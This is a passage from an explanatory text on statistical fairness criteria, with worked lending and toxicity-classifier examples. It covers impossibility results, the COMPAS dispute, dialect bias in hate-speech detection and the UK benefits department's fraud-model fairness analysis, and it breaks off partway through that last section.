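For group A, this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B, 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9%. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

The lender could give up equal precision instead, and Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. Usually that means setting a different threshold for each group, but with only two scores, the lender would have to refuse some applicants at random. The way to equalise both error rates with the fewest mistakes is to refuse about two-thirds of group A's high scorers, all of group B's high scorers and 8% of group B's low scorers. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false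 negative rate of 46%. But precision in group B falls to 65%, and the lender's mistakes rise from 400 to about 536.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.
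- People who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.

The lender's scores meet only the first. Reliable borrowers average 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B, and defaulters average 0.68 and 0.50.

A few lines of algebra show why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Suppose the other two conditions also hold, so that positives average y and negatives average x in both groups. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1.

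The two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of these exceptions. The same limits apply to any method of producing scores, including a human loan officer's judgment.

The four-fifths rule tests for equal selection rates, which also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues show that, in this case, a classifier can equalise selection rates and both error rates only if it selects at random. They advise auditors to compare base rates before relying on selection rates.

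### The COMPAS dispute

An argument over COMPAS drew attention to these results. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people in Broward County, Florida, with no recorded reoffence, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. Other researchers found the scores calibrated within each racial group.

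Both sides had a point. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants, in which 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. If scores above 4 out of 10 count as high-risk, Chouldechova's regression implies false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. Of the white defendants rated high-risk, 59% reoffended. COMPAS could have matched that precision for Black defendants while also lowering their false positive rate to 23% only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

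Unequal base rates make some gap unavoidable, but they don't determine its size. If COMPAS had the same precision and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the Black defendants' base rate of 51% would give a false positive rate of about 38%, rather than the actual 45%. Chouldechova also compared defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and type of charge. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers topics such as employment, housing and friends, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

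The harm from the gap in error rates depends on the penalty. If judges gave 12 extra months to everyone with a high-risk rating, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants.

### Gaps that developers can close

Base rates are far from the only source of gaps. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

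error rate = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even if the model made the best possible use of the recorded information. "Bias" has a narrow technical meaning here, namely the extra error that arises because the type of model is too rigid to fit the group's pattern. Variance is the extra error that comes from training on one particular sample, and it can be large for groups with few examples. (For yes-or-no predictions, the exact formula gives noise and variance weights that can be negative.)

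A gap in error rates between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more training examples can reduce variance. Only new kinds of information can reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups and developers lack such information, they can equalise the error rates only by making some people's predictions worse than necessary. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to randomise predictions for this purpose in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

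If 0.2 and 0.8 are the best estimates the lender can make, it can't predict which of them will turn out wrong. But suppose it starts reading bank statements and can sort people into calibrated scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The two groups' base rates are still 50% and 32%, but their false positive rates fall to 10% and 4%, and their false negative rates to 10% and 23%. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 14 points to 6, and the gap in false negative rates from 30 to 13. So even a gap that follows from base rates can be much larger than it has to be.

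On the Adult Income census data, Chen and colleagues' model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. They suggest the recorded information may explain men's pay better than women's in these jobs, in which case finer job categories could help.

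They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The model's error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, but similar shares of the two groups died (10.9% and 10.3%), so base rates can hardly explain the gap. An auditor who only noted that the groups differ might have missed a problem that more data or better notes could reduce.

### Comparing like with like

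If the developers have removed all avoidable error, any remaining gaps come from differences between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to sort these differences into patterns. The table shows the four simplest patterns, with invented examples, for models that don't use group membership.

| Pattern | Example | What accounts for gaps in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | More people in group A have irregular incomes, but people with irregular incomes default equally often in both groups | The recorded characteristics |
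| Outcome shift | The groups have the same incomes, but people in group A default more often because they have no relatives to borrow from, which nobody recorded | Neither characteristics nor true labels alone |
| Label shift | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both | The true labels |
| Presentation shift | A disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms | Neither characteristics nor true labels alone |

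In each of these cases, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others. A model that also uses group membership can be more accurate when the recorded information doesn't capture everything relevant about a group.

The controlled comparisons that Pfohl and colleagues recommend use weighting. The auditor picks a variable that might account for a gap, such as type of income, and weights people in the whole population so that it has the same mix of income types as the group. If the classifier performs as well on the group as on this weighted population, the mix of income types accounts for the gap.

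They tried this on US census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. Differences in recorded characteristics explained a good part of the gaps in predicting income. Those differences generally did not explain the gaps in predicting who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A controlled comparison can also make a bad classifier look fair. If the auditor weights the lender's group B applicants by score until half of them score 0.8, their false positive rate is exactly 20%, the same as in group A, so the mix of scores accounts for the whole gap. But suppose another lender ignores everything except group membership, giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.4, this lender would refuse every reliable borrower in group A and none in group B. Yet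 its scores are perfectly calibrated, and controlling for them would again explain the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues warn of this weakness and of a similar one that arises when auditors control for characteristics, because a poor fit can then look like a real difference between populations. Their analysis also assumes that the labels are accurate and the data are representative.

### Coins in two rooms

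None of this settles whether the first lender wrongs group A's reliable borrowers. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an example with coins to argue that unequal error rates don't in themselves make a classifier unfair.

Everyone receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. This method ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to do as well. The table shows one way the coins might be distributed, assuming they land heads exactly as often as labeled.

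| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

These gaps exist because room A's coins are easier to predict. The impossibility results don't force any of them, since the base rates are equal. Hedden lists eleven proposed statistical criteria for fairness, and this method violates all of them except calibration within groups. Since the method is plainly fair, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

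Coins could produce the lender's table too. If one room held 500 coins labelled 0.8 and 500 labelled 0.2, and the other held 200 labelled 0.8 and 800 labelled 0.2, every figure would be the same. So the figures alone can't show whether the lender is fair, because an unjust process could also produce them.

One objection is that people differ from coins, because each coin is labelled with its own true chance, whereas the lender has to estimate an applicant's risk from other people's behaviour. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a similar reply to Hedden, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and affect how people live. But Hedden claims only that the condition isn't always necessary for fairness, and one counterexample is enough to show that. Hedden also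 allows that violating the condition can be some evidence of unfairness.

### Who bears the mistakes

Hellman (2020) gives that evidence more weight in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starting from the difference between what to believe and what to do. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues him. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, while the two possible mistakes in a civil case are about equally bad.

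Hellman argues that equal precision mainly concerns belief. It lets the lender know how much confidence to place in a high score without knowing the applicant's group. Fairness usually concerns how people are treated, so it matters which mistakes the lender makes. The lender makes 200 mistakes about each group, but 100 of those about group A hurt the applicant, compared with 40 of those about group B.

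Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as unfair in itself. The data may be biased, or the algorithm may be adding to an earlier injustice.

The ratio raises false alarms fairly easily. By using a threshold of 0.5, the lender counts the two kinds of mistake as equally bad in both groups, and the ratios differ only because more of group A's applicants are high-risk. In the coin rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1 even though there is no injustice. If base rates differ, an auditor should expect some gap even from a good classifier, so finding one is weak evidence of unfairness. A gap that remains after a controlled comparison, or that is much larger than the base rates require, is better evidence.

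Hellman prefers to remedy this by making the model more accurate, which also worked for the lender with the bank statements. Improving accuracy may require using race. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending among white people but not among Black people, a model that includes race can give housing no weight for Black defendants. Many developers assume that American law forbids using race this way, but Hellman argues that the law allows more than they think.

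### What a score of 0.8 means

Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden's example does not rule out. Hedden supports it by arguing that a score should have the same value as evidence for everyone, whatever their group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't ensure this, because everyone belongs to many groups.

Hu imagines a classifier that gives a score of 8 to people who differ in race, age and sex, including Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. Among people with this score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't settle which percentage applies to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect classifier could be calibrated for every group that anyone belongs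 to.

The lender's scores could hide the same problem. Suppose that 100 of the 500 high scorers in group A have permanent jobs, and that only 40 of them would default, compared with 360 of the other 400. In total, 400 of the 500 would still default, so a score of 0.8 remains exactly right for group A. But the lender refuses the 100 people with permanent jobs, even though their 40% risk is below its own threshold.

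Hedden might reply that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group, such as a race. Hu doubts that any statistic can establish this. A lender who looks only at an applicant's score doesn't single out her membership in group A over her sex or age, and no one can tell from error counts which of these explains her score.

Hu's argument weakens a common reason for valuing calibration, though Hu accepts that there may be other reasons. Testing for calibration still has some use, because a failure reveals a definite fault. If only 60% of group A's high scorers defaulted, against 80% of group B's, the lender would know that its scores exaggerated the risk for many people in group A. But scores can pass the test even in the cases of the permanently employed applicants and the lazy lender who refuses everyone in group A.

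### Where base rates come from

The most serious objection to "the base rates explain it" is that the base rates may themselves be wrong or unjust.

Suppose 500 people in each group fall behind on their payments. The lender records all 500 in group A as defaulters. In group B, its staff quietly give 180 people more time and record them as having repaid. The recorded base rates are now 50% and 32%, as in the original table, although the groups behave identically. If all 180 had low scores, the true rate of falling behind among group B's low scorers is 42.5%, not the recorded 20%. An auditor who relied on the records would find perfect calibration and attribute the gap in error rates to the difference in base rates.

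Criminal records are open to the same doubt. COMPAS's critics and defenders both used new arrests as a proxy for new offences, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures putting police clearance rates at only 46% for violent crimes and 19% for property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates will differ even if the groups behave the same way. Hellman points to *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited drunk-driving arrests, but Justice Brennan objected that reckless young men were arrested while women who did the same were "chivalrously escorted home".

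Some scholars suggest predicting only arrests for violent crime, where biased policing may distort the data less. In Northpointe's main sample, the base rates for violent reoffending were 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, so the impossibility results would still apply.

Accurate base rates can also have unjust causes. For example, local employers may pay group A less for the same work, leaving its members without savings when something goes wrong. The lender's scores would be correct, but each refusal would add to the disadvantage. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice, and neither better labels nor a better model would remove it.

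Hedden would say the unfairness then lies in society or in how the lender uses the scores, and that the remedy may belong there too. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes.

This is good advice for a government that can do both. A lender can't set taxes or wages, and a reliable borrower it turns away gains nothing from learning that the classifier was fair. But the lender can choose how to respond to a high score, for example by offering a smaller loan or looking at the application again.

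The lender could also use the scores to help people. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools direct support to people with high scores. If the lender offered free debt advice to everyone scoring above 0.5, it would reach 80% of the people in group A who were heading for default but only 50% of those in group B. The scores and error rates would be the same, but now group B would have reason to complain.

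## How does the use of a text classifier change the meaning of a score shift?

Toxicity scores have at least as many uses as a lender's risk scores, because websites, researchers and software developers may all use the same model for different purposes.

### One shift, five uses

Suppose a toxicity model scores every harmless comment that mentions gay people 0.05 higher than a comparable comment that mentions no identity. Toxic comments score at least 0.70, whoever they mention. The table shows the scores of 1,000 harmless comments of each kind.

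| Number of harmless comments | 500 | 250 | 130 | 70 | 30 | 20 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if no identity is mentioned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.144 |
| Score if gay people are mentioned | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.194 |

No harmless comment scores above 0.60, so no pair is mis-ordered. The gap between the averages is highly significant (z ≈ 9). Both findings would be the same whoever operated the classifier, but the consequences for people would differ between operators.

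| Use | Rule | No identity mentioned | Gay people mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | Remove at 0.90 or above | 0% removed | 0% removed |
| Human review | Hold at 0.50 or above until a moderator has read the comment | 2% held | 5% held |
| Ranking | Show the 20 lowest-scoring comments first | 39% chance for a mild comment | 0% chance |
| Warning | Ask the writer to reconsider at 0.40 or above | 5% warned | 12% warned |
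| Monthly averages | Publish each forum's average score | 0.144 | 0.194 |

Automatic removal deletes no harmless comments at a threshold of 0.90, or at any other threshold above 0.60. If the website removed everything scoring 0.60 or above, it would delete 2% of the harmless comments about gay people and no other harmless comments.

The classifier sends 50 of every 1,000 harmless comments about gay people to the review queue, compared with 20 of every 1,000 other harmless comments. If comments are hidden until moderators read them a day later, 30 more writers per 1,000 miss the conversation they wanted to join. If comments stay online during review, the writers lose nothing, and the queue only takes up moderators' time.

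The shift can also change a comment's rank. In a thread with 100 harmless comments that mention no identity, in the same proportions as in the table, and one mild comment about gay people, that comment would score 0.05 without the shift. It would tie with 50 others and have a 20 in 51 chance of ranking in the first 20. With the shift, it scores 0.10 and ranks 51st. A shift of 0.05 has this large an effect because half the other comments score 0.05. Under an article about gay marriage, where every comment mentions gay people, the shift would leave the order unchanged.

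A man who mentions his husband in a comment about bus timetables is more likely to see the warning, which suggests that he has written something offensive. He can still post the comment, but he may decide not to.

Monthly averages include the whole shift. Suppose one forum is for gay readers and every comment mentions gay people, while another is about gardening. Even if the members are equally polite, the gay forum appears 35% more toxic. An advertiser that avoids forums with averages above 0.18 would drop it, which would hurt even members who have never posted. Comparing a forum with its own past is safer, but only if people keep talking about the same things. If the share of comments mentioning gay people rises from 10% to 50% during a Pride festival, the average goes up by 0.02 even if nobody becomes ruder.

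Researchers have often used toxicity scores for measurement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective. In 50 of them, researchers measured toxicity in online discussions, and in 61 they evaluated language models. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, which would distort any comparison of German and English forums. Jigsaw also retrained the model without always telling users. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. In a chart of monthly averages, a change like that would look like a real drop in toxicity.

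Another 29 papers used Perspective to filter language models' training text. If the filter discards too much text by or about gay people, the resulting models may perform worse on such text. This would harm the models' users, who may never have posted a comment on a site that Perspective scored.

### Kinds of harm

The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, also uses a toxicity model to show that fairness depends on use. It contrasts a website that filters comments with a public demo where visitors type a sentence and see its score. The demo doesn't remove or delay anything, so any harm comes from the score itself. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's early evaluations found that sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A visitor who typed that into a demo would see his description of himself rated as toxic, and changing the threshold wouldn't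 help. If the shift were only 0.05, he would probably have to try several versions of the sentence to notice it.

*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) separates allocational harms, in which groups receive unequal shares of tangible resources, from representational harms, in which a system portrays a group in a damaging way. Two of the five narrower types it describes are especially relevant here. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group, as when its members wait longer for a moderator. Disparagement reinforces the idea that a group deserves less respect, as the warnings and the demo might. The gay forum's average score could cause representational harm by making its members look abusive, and allocational harm if the forum lost its advertising as a result.

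Dev and colleagues classify Jigsaw's identity-word tests as measures of disparagement and erasure (a group's lack of adequate representation). A poor result on such a test is therefore evidence about how a model treats a group's name, not about how many harmless comments a website has deleted.

Google recommends that developers choose metrics based on who will experience the model's errors and how. In comment moderation, it recommends checking both false positives, which silence people, and false negatives, which expose them to abuse. In a camera app, failing to find someone's face is usually worse than finding a face that isn't there. Google treats a significant difference between a group and the overall result as a first sign of possible unfairness, and warns that even equal results on every metric don't guarantee that a system is fair.

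### Changing only the group's name

In the example, the extra 0.05 was easy to call an error because the comments were otherwise comparable. Auditors try to create this situation by writing pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 entries to a sentiment analysis competition. Each entry estimated the emotion in a text on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared scores for pairs of sentences such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". Other pairs used first names common among Black or white Americans. After a Bonferroni correction, 167 entries showed a significant difference by gender and 186 by race. Most of the entries that predicted anger, fear or sadness gave higher scores to sentences with Black names.

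These differences were mostly small, averaging at most 0.03 in the entries with significant results, although one pair differed by 0.34. In the entries without a significant difference, scores often changed more after the swap, as the gender results for anger show.

| Result for anger | Entries | Average gap where the woman's sentence scored higher | Average gap where the man's sentence scored higher |
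|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 12 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Significantly higher for women | 21 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Significantly higher for men | 13 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The test looks for a consistent direction. If an entry raises the woman's score in one pair and lowers it in the next, the differences cancel out and the test finds nothing. A small but consistent difference would distort a comparison of averages. The erratic entries would do less damage there, but they could more easily push an individual comment over a removal threshold. So an auditor who approved only the 12 entries without a significant difference might choose the worst ones for automatic removal. (Most of the entries without significant differences were also less accurate on real tweets.)

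Sample size also mattered, as it does in any significance test. When only the 44 emotionally neutral pairs for gender were used instead of all 1,584, the number of entries with significant differences fell from 167 to 29, although the average differences were, if anything, slightly larger.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad write that the practical effect of a small, consistent difference depends on the application. They mention a customer-support system that answers an angry man's call before an equally angry woman's. In a long queue sorted by anger score, a difference of even 0.02 could change which caller is answered first.

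Swap tests usually compare scores rather than decisions. The six swap metrics in Czarnowska and colleagues' survey all used the model's probabilities. An alternative in Google's guidance is the flip rate, the share of examples for which the swap changes the decision. At a removal threshold of 0.90, the invented toxicity model has a flip rate of zero for harmless comments, even though a swap test on scores would show a gap of 0.05.

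### When the right score changes

A swap test assumes that both sentences deserve the same score. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, examined when that assumption fails. Their formal requirement is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the score of a comment, f(x′) is its score after the swap, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. Their original toxicity model failed badly, giving "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They tried several remedies, including replacing every identity word with the same placeholder and penalizing the model during training whenever a swap changed its output.

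| Sentence | Original model | Placeholder | Strong training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both remedies produce equal scores, but the placeholder does this partly by raising the second sentence's score into the toxic range. At a threshold of 0.5, a website using the placeholder would remove both harmless sentences instead of one. The training penalty works much better on this pair. None of the remedies changed overall AUC much.

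But swapping one identity term for another sometimes changes a sentence's meaning. People use "That's so gay" as an insult, but hardly anyone uses "That's so straight" that way. Replacing "black power" with "white power" can make a harmless comment harmful. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals, and warn that demanding equal scores for both versions can hurt the more vulnerable group.

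Among test comments with identity words, Garg and colleagues' model with the strong penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric, meaning that the correct score depended on which group the comment mentioned. The new model also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, but none of those were asymmetric. The researchers had expected asymmetric cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those comments. The model still learned to treat identity words alike in toxic comments.

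Whether a comment's score should stay the same when one group's name is swapped for another depends partly on the comment. If the comment is harmless with either name, a difference in scores needs a good justification. If it is an attack, the two versions may do different amounts of harm, and identical scores may fail to reflect something important about them.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. It introduced eight sets of 2,000 questions, and in each set the right answer distinguishes between groups for only half the questions. For example, a model should know that if a shop bans headwear, American employment law protects a job applicant's hijab but not a baseball cap.

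They measure two abilities. "Difference awareness" is the share of the first 1,000 questions for which the model picks the correct group. "Contextual awareness" is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model distinguished between groups in the second 1,000 questions, where it shouldn't have. A model that picked the correct group 700 times and wrongly distinguished 300 times would score 0.70 on both.

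Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on popular fairness benchmarks scored at least 0.95 on them, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling three of the larger models to avoid bias nearly always reduced their difference awareness. After that instruction, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said instead that neither sex was.

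Half of the question sets concern facts, such as law or population figures, and are hard to object to. The others depend on values. One of them assumes an accusation is more harmful when it matches a stereotype, so calling a Muslim a terrorist is worse than calling an atheist one. Wang and colleagues accept that people may disagree, and suggest choosing only the sets that suit a particular use.

They also point out that moderators often have to decide how urgently to deal with a comment, not just whether to remove it. If a site deletes both accusations automatically, it doesn't matter that one scores 0.95 and the other 0.92. But a small team that reads the worst comments first may have good reason to want the accusation against Muslims at the top, in which case the score shift is part of what the classifier is meant to provide.

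### Dialect

Swapping a name doesn't change the rest of a sentence, but groups can also differ in how they write. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many Black Americans use it, though not necessarily all the time.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. The classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English (AAE) tweets that the workers considered inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because the workers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually agree with the labels.

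Those labels were doubtful. Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, telling some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Workers who weren't told the dialect said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for workers who were told. If the original workers also called harmless AAE tweets offensive, the real false positive rate may be higher than 46.3%.

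Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on millions of unlabelled tweets, where it gave AAE tweets about twice the average probability of being offensive. To call this bias, they had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, and they acknowledge that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of social norms. Their result from labelled tweets doesn't depend on that assumption.

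*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber that also found this pattern in classifiers trained on all five Twitter datasets it examined. Annotators' attitudes may contribute. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist. The association was statistically significant but weak (r = 0.089), so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

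Swear words explain a good deal more. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained a classifier on the same labelled tweets and applied it to AAE tweets. It labelled as offensive 96% of the roughly 6,000 that contained swear words. When the researchers substituted milder words with similar meanings, the figure fell to 64%, although only 78% of a sample of 50 tweets kept their meaning and lost all their swear words. Four types of AAE grammar made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund's reproduction, *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of replacing swear words but found that its size depended on the method of replacement.

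Penalizing swear words no matter who swears is reasonable for a children's website that bans them, but poorly suited to a site that wants to remove abuse, because many of these words are ordinary and friendly in AAE. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, though AAE speakers understand both as harmless. A gap that large would affect all five uses, including automatic removal at 0.90.

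The loss of comments is only one concern. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett and colleagues argue that such systems repeat the old injustice of stigmatising AAE speakers and shutting them out. On that view, raising the removal threshold would not be enough if the same scores still appeared in warnings or published averages.

Some words also change meaning depending on who says them. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber discuss a form of the n-word that many Black people use innocently. They agree that filters shouldn't penalise Black people for using it, but note that this leaves open what to do when someone else does. A classifier given only the text has to give both speakers the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them.

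### After Perspective

Perspective, the source of many of these findings, will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it. They add that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that it was worse than its competitors.

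Many platforms are turning to language models instead. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether it used the slur in a reclaimed way, for example to express pride or friendship. None of the systems reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over the general-purpose models.

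Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This affected only systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The test was small, and newer models than GPT-4o may do better. The annotators were also asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, though a platform usually can't know this. Some of the moderation systems don't judge reclamation, so Chance and Chang had to treat a flag from those systems as a judgment that the post was derogatory, even though the system might have flagged it for another reason.

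Language models may also react to different features of a dialect than older classifiers do. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models tended to continue AAE text in standard English, and that sentence structure was the strongest trigger. Grammar made little difference in the older classifiers that Harris and colleagues tested. The 2026 experiment didn't involve moderation, but it gives auditors a reason to test for more than swear words when a platform changes systems.

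A platform that replaces Perspective will also need new thresholds, because a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in two different models. Some replacements don't provide a score. WildGuard, which Chance and Chang tested, outputs only yes or no for questions such as whether a request is harmful. An auditor can still compare how often it flags each group's harmless comments, but can't see how close the unflagged comments came to being flagged, and the operator has no threshold to adjust.

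## How did the UK benefits department judge significant gaps in its fraud classifier?

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions built its fraud classifier for a single purpose, to score requests for Universal Credit advances by their risk of fraud. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't cover their bills before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay.

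The department used to make claimants attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Then it let people apply online. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department received 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in roughly the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department responded with several new controls. It has used the model since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

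### From score to caseworker

*Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions' transparency record from December 2025, describes a model trained on the outcomes of earlier requests for advances. The model estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. If it rates a request as high-risk, a caseworker reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance before the department pays anything.

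The caseworker doesn't see the score and isn't told that a model picked the request. Caseworkers also get some control requests, so that they aren't reviewing only requests the model flagged. Applicants can appeal against a refusal or ask for another advance, and a refusal doesn't decide their underlying claim for Universal Credit.

UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department ran weekly fairness checks because of some evidence of bias involving older claimants. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department had found statistically significant gaps in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it tested (age, disability, marital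 status and nationality). The department nevertheless had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

The department had blacked out the details, including which age groups the model was more likely to wrongly flag. Outsiders knew that the gaps were significant but not whether the model referred one group 2% more often than another or ten times as often. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also wanted to see results. Its members worried about delays to legitimate claims and about a model learning human biases from historical data, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*.

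### Two ratios for each group

In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published a much fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The analysts randomly picked one request from each person who had made several, which avoids the problem of repeated tests on the same people in the Boston hair-testing case.

They compared groups on two measures:

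- The referral rate is the share of scored requests that the model rated as high-risk.
- The upheld rate is the share of those referrals in which the caseworker refused the advance. This is the model's precision, if every refusal was correct.

For each measure, the analysts divided each group's rate by the rate for the group with the most requests. They used 95% confidence intervals to check whether each ratio differed significantly from 1. They also used the four-fifths rule to judge the size of the difference, calling a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

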